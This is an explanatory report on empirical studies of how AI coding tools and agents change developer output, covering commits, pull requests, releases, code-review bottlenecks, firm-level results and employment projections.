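### The same test on tools without AI

To see how much busy spells around adoption distort the results, the researchers ran the same procedure on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its users, like Claude Code's, leave a settings file in the repository.

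Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro subscribers were making 14% more commits than matched developers, which could easily be chance, and Docker users were making 23% more. Docker may save developers time, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the distortion. Subtracting all of it still leaves interactive agents with 86% more commits.

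The test is less reassuring at the two ends of the chain. Each of the two tools without AI came with about 180% more lines of code, not far below the 228% for code completion. Docker users also gained more than code completion users in files, pull requests and releases. Demirer and colleagues write that these tools have much smaller effects than AI tools at every step. That is true for interactive agents at the steps up to and including projects, but not for code completion.

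Subtracting Docker's 12% from interactive agents' gain in releases leaves 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Docker packages software for delivery, so some of its 12% is probably a real effect, and 8% is probably too low. But the evidence that agents increased releases is much weaker than the evidence that they increased commits.

The company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed also found gains from code completion, with users making 26% more pull requests. Demirer and colleagues cite this as a check on their own estimate of 36% more commits. But the trials measured pull requests, for which Demirer and colleagues estimate an 11% increase. The trial results were noisy enough to be consistent with that figure too.

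By contrast, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that developers' coding effort stayed about the same after they began using agents. It followed 669 agent users in 103 repositories, alongside 228 developers over the same months from repositories without agent activity. The agent users wrote much longer pull request descriptions and tested somewhat more. Some of the comparison developers may have used AI privately, which would hide an effect. The year-earlier match could instead overstate the tool's effect, because it would include anything else that made developers speed up more during 2025 than during 2024. A doubling of commits seems too large to come entirely from such a trend, but nobody has measured how much of it does.

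### A model of production in steps

The idea behind the human bottleneck is older than AI coding tools. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a chain of tasks in which a failure at one can ruin the value of the rest. The economist Charles Jones made a similar argument in 2011 about "weak links" in whole economies. In 2026 he showed that fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues apply this reasoning to the successive steps of making one program.

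In the model, each step combines the output of the step below with further effort, such as deciding which changed files belong together in a commit. AI can either amplify a person's effort, as code completion does for someone typing, or produce the work itself, which a person then has to review before it counts.

In symbols, the output of step s is

y_s = [α·y_(s−1)^ρ + (1 − α)·e_s^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

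Here y_(s−1) is the output of the step below, α is the weight on it, e_s is the effective effort at this step, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Effective effort depends on how AI takes part:

- If AI amplifies a person's effort h, then e_s = B·h, and B is at least 1.
- If AI produces an amount of work a, then e_s = min(a, φ·h), where φ is the amount of AI work that one unit of human effort can review.

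A reviewer who can check two pull requests an hour and has five hours can check ten, whether the agent opened ten or a hundred. A better model raises φ if its code needs less checking. If φ grew without limit, nobody would have to review anything and the human limit at that step would disappear.

When the lower step's output grows by a factor A and effort at the next step stays as it was, output there grows by the factor in the general version of Amdahl's law:

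[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The weight θ is the percentage by which this step's output rises when the step below produces 1% more.

An invented example shows how severe the limit can be. Take an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, and put half the weight on the lower step, so θ = 0.5. An AI tool then triples the lower step's output:

[0.5 × 3^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5185^(−1/3) = 1.24

When the lower step's output triples, the next step produces 1.24 times as much as before. If the lower step's output grew without limit, the first term would vanish and the next step would produce 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, times as much, so tripling already gives almost all the possible benefit. Putting 1.24 into the formula as the new A gives 1.10 for the step after that, so a tripling at the bottom becomes a 10% gain two steps later.

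### Estimating the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from code completion alone, because it helps only with writing lines of code, so any gains at later steps must have come from the extra lines. They started from the 228% increase in lines and searched for the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the gains at the other five steps, assuming the same values at each step. The best fit was an elasticity of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on the lower step, compared with 0.5 in the invented example.

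The weight θ sets how fast the gain fades overall. A low σ concentrates the loss at the first step. This happened with code completion, where lines rose 228% but files rose only 51%, and the gain shrank more slowly after that.

The next table shows the percentage gains that the formula predicts when applied step by step with these values. For interactive agents, the calculation starts from their 741% increase in lines of code and assumes they have no other effect.

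| Step | Code completion, observed | Code completion, formula | Interactive agents, observed | Interactive agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51 | 54 | 187 | 58 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 | 32 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 | 20 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 | 9 |

The formula fits the code completion data well, but it has two free parameters and five data points to match, so a good fit is fairly easy to get. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

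The first figure, the gain in lines of code, is also the least reliable in the study. GitHub Pro subscribers, whom the researchers matched in the same way and for the same year, wrote 179% more lines without any AI, though that estimate has a very wide margin of error. Subtracting their gains from those of code completion users leaves about 49% more lines and 25% more files. This makes the first drop, the main sign of a low elasticity, much less steep. The elasticity may still be well below 1, but I would not put much weight on the estimate of 0.25.

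### Why the point of entry matters

If the estimates are roughly right, an unlimited supply of AI-written lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%, and code completion had already reached that level in 2022. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping at later steps.

A modest gain late in the chain can be worth more than an enormous one at the start. In the invented example, suppose a second tool raises the second step's output by 30% and leaves the bottom step alone. The third step's output then rises by 11%. A tool that multiplied the bottom step's output without limit would raise the third step's by only 10%, because it could raise the second step's by at most 26%.

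The results for agents fit this. The formula predicts that interactive agents would raise pull requests by 20% if they only wrote lines of code, but developers opened 65% more. Demirer and colleagues attribute the excess to the agents' direct help with files, commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents raised commits by 34%, close to the predicted 32%, but they raised pull requests by 72%, because opening a pull request is part of what they do. These figures count pull requests opened, not all of which were merged, and an agent that opens one can still leave the review to someone else.

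Autonomous work has spread since the study's data ended. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40%, or 110 million, in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). By the model's logic, this shift should matter more for finished software than a further rise in lines of code, provided someone has time to review the pull requests.

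### Are people the cause?

The pattern is consistent with a human bottleneck. Gains are largest where AI does the work, shrink at the steps where people still do it, and shrink less for tools that handle more of the steps. But the formula treats human effort at the later steps as fixed, because the full problem, in which developers choose how to divide their time, has no simple solution.

The assumption matters a great deal. In the invented example, tripling the lower step raised the next one by a factor of 1.24. If developers also put 50% more effort into that next step, using hours they no longer spend typing, the factor becomes 1.82. So gains can still be large when the elasticity is low, but only if people move to the later steps.

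GitHub's records don't show how developers spent their time, so the elasticity estimate could be too high or too low. If developers moved time into review and release work and releases still rose by only 20%, code and human attention are even poorer substitutes than the estimate implies. If they used the saved time to start side projects or supervise more agents, they may have given the later steps less attention, which would partly explain why the gains shrank between code and releases.

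The gains could also shrink for reasons other than human limits. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count and exaggerates the first drop. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness cannot affect commits, pull requests or releases, and that developers using code completion accept or reject each suggestion themselves. They also consider whether AI leads people to split the same work into more commits. The average commit did not get smaller, and extra commits and pull requests would in any case make the shrinkage look milder than it is.

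In the model, the output of the last step represents the quality of the released software, but the data show only whether a project issued a release. Many projects release on a schedule, and one contributor's extra work rarely changes that schedule. The gain in releases also grew slowly after adoption, so a longer study might find a larger one.

The study has no direct measure of quality, so the researchers infer it from how much people use new apps. In the app stores they studied, use did not rise with the number of apps. The sample is also mostly public code. In November 2025, the public traces picked up only 24% of all users of GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest worked solely in private repositories. Among the users the traces did pick up, 73% of activity was public, so the data on them are fairly complete. The sample largely omits companies' internal software, where managers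 decide what to release and colleagues must approve changes.

Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if models write code that needs less review or take over more of the later steps. Each generation of tools has already reached further along the chain. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), published in the MIT business school's magazine, Demirer suggests that firms use smaller teams, move the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software, and use AI tools to cut the time that approvals take. He expects AI to do less where a process depends on technical or institutional knowledge.

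That advice drops the model's assumption that effort is fixed, and would work only if firms know which later step is slowing them down. GitHub's public records show gains shrinking from one count to the next, but not which step delays the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, trace the loss inside firms to code review.

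## Code review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams for their managers. Jellyfish combines GitHub activity with staff lists, calendars, use of AI tools, and entries in Jira, a program where teams list the work to be done and mark it finished. The data include several things that GitHub's public records leave out, such as how long each change waited for review and whether the firm finished the work it had planned. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but had no say over its scientific content.

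After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote much more code, and that code took much longer to get through review. The economists found only a small increase in finished work in one version of their paper and no detectable increase in another.

### Comparing firms that adopted at different times

The study uses a difference-in-differences design with staggered adoption dates. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March 2025, a second in October, and a third never does. From March to October, the second and third firms show what would probably have happened at the first without agents. After October, only the third firm does.

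Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates are close to accidental, so the firms would have followed similar trends without the tools. Before buying, a firm gathers information, gets security and legal approval and runs a small pilot, and the time this takes varies widely for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The tools were not assigned at random, and this argument is reasonable for gaps of a few months but weaker for firms that hold out for years or buy agents because a big project is about to start.

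In an earlier article on Jellyfish's website, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. The measured effect is smaller because some developers at licensed firms never use the tool and some at unlicensed firms use private accounts. These estimates therefore describe what happens to a whole firm when it buys agents, whereas Demirer and colleagues' much larger figures describe individuals who chose to use them.

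Chen and Stratton measure finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is running in the live product, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues. At the invoicing firm from the first section, payment reminders would be an epic, and the switch that turns them off would be an issue. If AI led teams to put more work into each issue, the count would understate the gain. To check for this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

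Counts of resolved issues miss the fixes developers make without filing an issue, and these may become more common when an agent makes them easy. A team can also resolve only the issues that somebody has written down. If managers plan the same number of features as before, the count cannot rise for long, however quickly the team writes and reviews code.

### The August and November versions

The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and the November version covers 655 firms up to August. The November figures here come from two secondary accounts, which agree on every estimate they both give. They are Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, in a newsletter on software design, and Yamashita (山下, 2026), *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算*, on the Japanese news site ITmedia. "Assistants" are tools that suggest code as the developer types or answer questions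 in a chat window.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Recorded work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Assistants: lines of code | +12% | +30.4% |
| Assistants: pull requests | +5% | +20.9% |
| Assistants: resolved issues | no significant change | −1.5% |
| Agents: lines of code | +30% | +44.0% |
| Agents: pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Agents: resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
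| Agents: resolved epics | no significant change | +18.0% |
| Agents: review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Agents: comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

According to Yamashita, the November estimates describe firms twelve months after adoption, and the effect of agents is in addition to that of the assistants the firms already had.

In August, Chen and Stratton could not detect any rise in finished work from agents, and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. In November, their best estimate was a 13.7% rise. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the November estimate was on the border of statistical significance. Its margin of error was therefore about as wide as the estimate itself, and the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 27%.

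### Is finished work starting to follow?

There are good reasons to think the change is real. Agents improved during the five extra months, and people gave them more to do. The agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of usage records by OpenAI staff and contractors, found that the number of people using Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. The estimates for assistants are also evidence that the change is real. If a change of method had inflated every estimate, resolved issues should have risen for assistants too, but neither version shows a gain in finished work for them.

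However, the sample or the method clearly changed. The November version has 63 fewer firms, even though it covers more months and far more events. The estimated effect of assistants on lines of code also rose from 12% to 30.4%. Five more months of data can hardly explain that rise, because Copilot has been on sale since 2022 and the August data probably already included the first year of use at most firms that ever bought an assistant. Whatever raised that estimate may also have raised the estimate for agents.

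The comparison group is another possible cause. Measuring an effect twelve months after adoption with data that end in August 2026 requires firms that had agents by August 2025 and, ideally, others that still had none a year later. A software firm without agents in the summer of 2026 is probably unusual. If such firms were also stagnating, adopters would look better than they should.

A more useful comparison is pass-through, the share of a gain at one step that reaches the next. In the November version, resolved issues rose 13.7% and pull requests 35.7%, so about 38% of the gain in pull requests reached finished work. In the August version the share was at most 12/23, or 52%. Both versions fit a pass-through of a bit over a third. On these figures, firms are finishing more mainly because they are writing more, and there is no sign yet that a larger share of the gain reaches finished work.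 Applying the November method to data ending in March would show how much of the change came from the extra months, but neither account mentions doing this.

### How review holds work up

Before firms adopted agents, a pull request took an average of 3.56 days to be approved and merged after submission, according to Yamashita. Twelve months after adoption, it took about two days longer. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the time from the start of review to the merge grew by 58.5%.

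When reviewers are already busy, delays can grow much faster than the number of pull requests. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 pull requests a week and receive 7. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to the end of review as 1/(10 − 7) of a week, or 2.3 days. If developers submit 23% more, as in the August version, 8.6 arrive each week and the average time more than doubles to 1/(10 − 8.6) of a week, or about 5 days.

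A longer delay does not by itself reduce output, though. If every change takes two days longer, a firm still finishes as many each month after the first two days. Output falls when the queue keeps growing, when developers abandon unapproved changes, or when review takes time from other work. Chen and Stratton's explanation depends mainly on the time taken by review. Using a model of software production fitted to their data, they estimate that agents cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%.

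Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and codes for 14 of them, the middle of the 30 to 40% range that Yamashita reports. After the shift, the engineer codes for 10.8 hours. If planning and meetings take as long as before, the other 3.2 hours go to review, which rises from 7.3 hours to 10.5. The engineer now spends about as long reading other people's code as writing code, but produces 44% more lines than before, or about 1.9 times as many per hour of coding. These figures are rough because they mix the model's estimates with direct measurements, but they show how a large gain per hour of coding can become a modest gain per engineer.

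In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer had already worked on that code. Woodruff argues from this that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, so firms cannot quickly expand it by hiring. He adds that a randomly chosen reviewer would have known the code in 17.2% of cases, but that figure is exactly 100 minus 82.8, so it is more likely the share of reviews by people new to the code. Without a true random baseline, it is hard to tell how strongly firms prefer reviewers who have worked on the code, since at a small firm almost anyone would have done so.

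The economists interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague had time to review the junior engineer's work about once a week, which limited how quickly changes could be approved.

Firms had begun to spread reviewing across more workers. In the August version, the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14% after agents arrived, according to the Ars Technica extract in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Developers may not be willing to do much more reviewing. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, notes that they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on it.

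Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports the same pressure. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

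### More code or worse code?

Reviewers can become overloaded because more code arrives or because each piece of code needs more work. More reviewers or better review tools would help with volume. If agents submit poorer drafts than people did, the model is part of the bottleneck, and a better model would ease it even if firms didn't change how they review.

The best evidence for poorer drafts is that the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25% after firms adopted agents. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the August version at length. Extra volume gives reviewers no reason to reject a larger share, and hurried reviewers might be expected to approve more. The average pull request did not get significantly bigger. Pipeline Mag concludes that the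 drafts are the bottleneck and that adding reviewers addresses the wrong problem.

The invented team shows that this conclusion is too strong. If a returned pull request needs one more review of the same length, then raising the share returned from 13% to 25% adds about 11% to the work per request and cuts the reviewers' capacity from 10 requests a week to 9. With 7 still arriving each week, the average time rises 47%, from 2.3 days to 3.4. By this arithmetic, the returned drafts alone could produce a delay close to the one in the August version, and the extra requests alone could produce a longer one. Together they would push the average time past two weeks. Real firms saw a rise of only about 50%, presumably because they moved people into review.

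The 35% rise in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because by March 2026 AI review tools were writing 23.3% of all review comments. If Chen and Stratton's count includes those comments, and the tools wrote almost none before agents arrived, then comments from people rose by only about 3.5% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). Most of the extra comments would then come from tools that comment freely, and would be weak evidence of the quality of the drafts.

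Reviewers may also have become stricter. The junior engineer who waited a week for approval said the firm began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like that increases the number of requests sent back and the time they take, even if the code is no worse on average. This is one account from 21 interviews, and nobody has counted how many firms did the same.

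Reviewers can also find AI-written code harder to judge, whatever its quality. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes.

Elsewhere, the amount of code to review appears to have grown more. At Meta, according to Houck, the lines of code in each change merged by a person rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, that is about three times as many lines per developer to review. Houck's own firm, DX, which measures developer productivity, found that the median pull request grew by 64%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the vendor Faros AI of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged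 98% more pull requests, each 154% larger on average, and review took 91% longer. Those teams completed 21% more tasks, so here too completed work grew much less than code did.

Chen and Stratton's figures imply that pull requests hardly grew in size. Lines of code rose 44% and the number of pull requests rose 35.7%, so the average pull request had about 6% more lines. The August figures give the same result. The vendor data describe heavy users or a single very large company, while Jellyfish's firms include many developers who barely used the agents they had been given, so large changes from a few people could have little effect on the average. Volume may therefore matter much more at firms where most developers rely on agents than Chen and Stratton's averages suggest.

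In the economists' model, AI can affect both the quantity and the quality of the code developers produce. They write that if quality is the cause of the delay, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". They have not measured how much of the delay comes from quantity and how much from quality, but the rise in returned work makes it likely that the models' shortcomings cause part of what looks like a human bottleneck. The agents that METR tried in early 2025 often left out tests and documentation, the kind of omission that leads reviewers to send code back.

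Woodruff sees the review queue as a safeguard. Days earlier, he had written that most teams facing much more code would approve it without reading it. He withdrew the claim after seeing the November version, because review had become slower and more thorough. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was slightly negative. Since developers were producing 44% more lines, that would mean fewer reported bugs per line. If so, part of the gap between code written and work finished would come from reviewers catching bugs before customers saw them.

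Woodruff points out that bug reports in Jira are very different from a count of outages, and that the paper has no data on outages. He also suspects that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

### Employment

Firms might use the gains from agents to produce the same software with fewer engineers. After firms adopted agents, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment, measured by how many people list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn, or in engineering employment, measured by the number of active workers in Jellyfish's records. In the August version, they could rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

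The second limit is loose. In the November version, the economists' model predicts that once firms have adjusted their staffing, output will be 16.1% higher than without AI and engineering employment 13.2% lower. Employment falls because the model assumes that demand for software grows by less than engineers' productivity. The August data could not exclude a 13.2% cut. Such a cut could also go unnoticed in total employment, because at a firm where a fifth of the staff are engineers it would reduce the whole workforce by only 2.6%. So far, the data neither support nor contradict the prediction.

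### Two futures for review

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the years to 2031, assuming continued technical progress in coding. In one scenario, review stays a human task and gets no faster, and output rises to 57.8% above its level before AI and then levels off, with 10.3% fewer engineers. In the other, review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, and the number of engineers falls by 76.2%.

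Dividing output by employment gives the change in output per engineer. If review stays slow, each engineer produces about 1.76 times as much as before AI, and if review speeds up, about 18.5 times as much. The first figure is a little above the Amdahl ceiling of 1.43 to 1.67 times for a step that takes 30 to 40% of the hours. The levelling off is therefore what one would expect if coding time shrank towards nothing and the rest of the job stayed the same.

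The second figure needs more than fast review, because engineers also plan and attend meetings. If that work took even a tenth of their time and did not speed up, Amdahl's law would cap output per engineer at ten times its old level. To reach 18.5 times, the work that does not speed up could have taken at most about 5% of their time. So the scenario holds only if planning and meetings also take less time, or if they do not limit output as Amdahl's law predicts. That is a large assumption, because other developers blame those steps for much of the delay in making software.

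The job losses depend on demand. In the faster scenario, firms sell about 4.4 times as much software with fewer than a quarter as many engineers. If customers wanted 18.5 times as much, no engineers would lose their jobs. No one knows how much software people would buy if it became that cheap, and a forecast based on responses to small price changes may not hold for enormous ones.

The slower scenario is probably too pessimistic about models. It in effect assumes that five years of progress will leave reviewers no faster, which seems unlikely if about half of the delay comes from poor drafts. Better drafts need less checking, so a reviewer should get through more of them even without an AI reviewer.

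Whether review can speed up as fast as coding is much less certain. By March 2026, about 80% of the firms in the August version had used an AI review tool, but only 10.8% of pull requests involved one. Among the LeadDev respondents, 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent reviewing its own code may miss an error because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused it.

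Jellyfish tested an AI reviewer, Cursor's Bugbot, with 18 of its own engineers, and the number of pull requests they completed more than doubled. The company says the engineers shipped code differently rather than working more or writing more code, and it warns that more pull requests don't necessarily mean more productivity.

Woodruff worries about what managers will do after seeing the 341.4% figure. A firm can shorten the time to approval by making changes smaller and tests better, so that people understand each change sooner. It can also raise the limit under which changes pass automatically, or set targets for how fast people must approve. Both approaches look like faster review on a dashboard, and a firm that took the second might learn the difference only months later, from an outage.

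## A company that set out to double its output

Woodruff worries that managers will speed up approval by letting more changes through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant case, a software company that doubled its pull requests per developer in under a year while handing much of its code review to AI.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its several hundred research and development engineers and asked them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company sells an online platform that other businesses use to support their customers, and its oldest code dates from 2012. It paid for commercial AI tools and did not limit how many people used them or how much. He et al. therefore read their results as an upper bound on what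 firms can expect. The company gave the researchers its GitHub records and tool usage logs from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and took no part in the analysis.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the officer's measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, output rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3 a month, so new hires do not explain the increase. Output hardly changed when the email went out and approached double only in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, up from almost none.

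### How much of the doubling came from AI

Developers chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already far more productive than their coworkers. So He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months.

In the main estimate, a developer's pull requests rise by about 12% when they start using AI, then keep rising with the total number of lines AI has written for them. Each doubling of that total is associated with about 1.7% more pull requests, which adds about 31% at the totals developers had reached by April 2026. Together, the two increases bring output to 1.46 times what it would be without AI.

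Most of that figure rests on the second part, which is only an association. The quarter of adopters who used AI most eventually produced about three times as much as before, average users gained 5 to 26%, and light users gained nothing. But He and colleagues grouped people by how much they used AI after adopting it, so these results don't show that heavy use caused the gains. Someone with a lot to ship will use AI more and complete more pull requests, even if AI doesn't make them more productive.

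Two stricter methods, which economists designed for cases where people adopt at different times, give smaller estimates. They compare each adopter only with developers who have not adopted yet. By early 2026 few non-adopters remained, and their output was rising too. Suppose a developer starts using AI in January and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 by April, while the few colleagues without AI go from 20 to 25. The estimated effect of AI is then 30/25, or 1.2 times. That is correct if the colleagues sped up for reasons unrelated to AI. If they sped up because AI reviewers approved their work sooner, the true effect is closer to 1.5 times.

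Some developers in the comparison group appear to have used AI. Of the 113 developers recorded in the usage logs as never adopting, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

| What the estimate compares | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 with April 2026 | 109% |
| Jump at adoption plus accumulated use, against colleagues in the same month | 46% |
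| One average step at adoption, against colleagues in the same month | 22% |
| One average step, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18%, not statistically significant |
| One average step, Borusyak and co-authors' method | 14%, borderline |

The stricter methods estimate an average over the months since adoption, so they should be compared with the 22% in the third row, not the 46%, which applies to usage in April 2026. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's throughput by between 1.5 times, if none of the rise shared by all developers came from AI, and 2.09 times, if all of it did. The lower estimate is less certain than it sounds because it assumes that accumulated use causes the gain.

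### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Microsoft, a much larger company, saw gains of a similar size after it gave its engineers two agents that run in a text terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by three Microsoft employees, analyzes that rollout. Engineers there had used Copilot inside their code editors for years, so the study measures what terminal agents added to existing AI tools.

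*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* uses a method called synthetic control. It fits a statistical model to data from the 461 days before the rollout, relating the adopters' merged pull requests to those of engineers who never used either tool. The model then uses the non-users' output to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged after 5 January 2026 without the agents. The adopters, defined as everyone active who used either tool in the first week, merged 24% more than predicted over the next 115 days (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

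The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and got an effect of −1.1%, with a range from −10.6% to 8.6%. This makes it unlikely that the adopters were already pulling ahead of the comparison group before the actual rollout, but it doesn't rule out that many of them began a busy project in January. As in the company trials of Copilot, reviewing the adopters' extra pull requests may also have slowed the comparison group, which would make the estimate for the actual rollout a little too high.

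The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% across March and April. The two intervals overlap widely, and the researchers conclude that the gain held, but the figures are equally consistent with a gain that had shrunk by a third. The data stop on 29 April because Microsoft announced soon afterwards that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences, which would have muddled any later comparison. Four months is also too short to reveal a slow decline.

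Engineers also merged more in weeks when they used the agents more. Compared with their own weeks without the agents, they merged 15% more in weeks when they used them on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more. As at the other company, this may be partly because engineers used the agents more in weeks when they had more work ready to merge.

Microsoft's 24% gain is close to the early gains He and colleagues found, with output at 1.32 times its earlier level three months after adoption and 1.27 times at six months. It is also not far from the 35.7% that Chen and Stratton estimated for whole firms after a year. Gains of a quarter to a half in pull requests now look fairly ordinary, but a doubling does not. The case company doubled its output only when everyone's output rose at once in early 2026.

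### Practice or better models

Whether gains will keep growing depends partly on where they come from. Gains from practice should level off once developers have learned the tools, but gains from better models can keep growing for as long as the models improve.

He and colleagues found that developers' output was more closely related to how much they had used AI than to how long they had had access to it. Developers who had had the tools for nine months but barely used them gained little. This is consistent with learning by doing, but equally consistent with busy people using AI more.

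Adoption raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown METR measured on large, old projects in 2025. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so it is unclear whether age or technology explains the difference. The company went from about 500 repositories to over 1,000 during the study, so its developers had plenty of new code to work in. A firm whose engineers mostly maintain an old system should expect smaller gains.

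The researchers then tested whether new models had an effect. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If better models helped, AI users should have pulled further ahead of non-users after each release, but they did not clearly do so after any of them. The researchers also ran the test as if a model had come out in August 2025, when none had, and found an effect about as large as those of some real releases.

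This is weak evidence that models didn't matter. Only 36 developers had even one month without AI after Opus 4.6, so the estimate for that release is very imprecise. It is consistent with AI users gaining about 10% more than non-users or falling about 45% behind them. The method also excludes anything that helped everyone in the same month, such as a better model inside the AI reviewers, and the logs do not record which model a developer used. In the company's timeline, the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that models may have played a role.

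A US export control directive created a cleaner test when it cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used the model on public GitHub projects. During the cutoff, most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of the developers' pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (range −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also compared the week before and the week after a set of ordinary model upgrades in 2026. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests than those who did not (−4.9% to 10.2%).

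The share of pull requests merged had little room to rise because it was already above 90%. In Hua's sample, authors merged 95% of pull requests themselves, so a merge meant only that the author was satisfied. The weekly count has no such ceiling, but one week is a short time to learn what a new model can do. Demirer and colleagues followed early Claude Code users for months and saw the users' commits climb sharply after Opus 4.5.

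Hua's explanation is that developers give agents tasks the older model could already do. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions stayed the same length and mentioned the same number of files, and the share of new features did not change. If Hua is right, the limit arises well before review, in which tasks people think to delegate. Engineers at Microsoft say this is changing gradually. One used Copilot CLI to split a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer "never would have taken on in the past".

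### Did developers game the target?

He and colleagues checked in several ways whether developers had inflated the count, for instance by splitting their work, and the results mostly suggest that they had not.

Most of the gain began when each person started using AI, and the rise tied to the June email was only about 10%. If developers had been responding to pressure, everybody's output should have risen soon after the email. Pull requests also got larger, whereas splitting work would have made them smaller. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain a little of the increase. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days account for at most an estimated fifth of the gain.

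The added work was not mostly routine either. At April 2026 levels of use, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as they would have without AI, 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. These categories are based on pull request titles, and AI tools write tidier titles than people do, which may exaggerate the shift toward features and fixes.

None of this shows how much the extra code was worth. Lines per pull request rose while the number of files each one touched stayed the same, which could mean the code was wordier. The extra bug fixes could have repaired old faults or new ones that AI introduced. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not count finished features. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, finished work grew a bit over a third as much as pull requests did. If the same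 ratio held here, which nobody has checked, doubling the pull requests would have produced roughly 40% more finished work.

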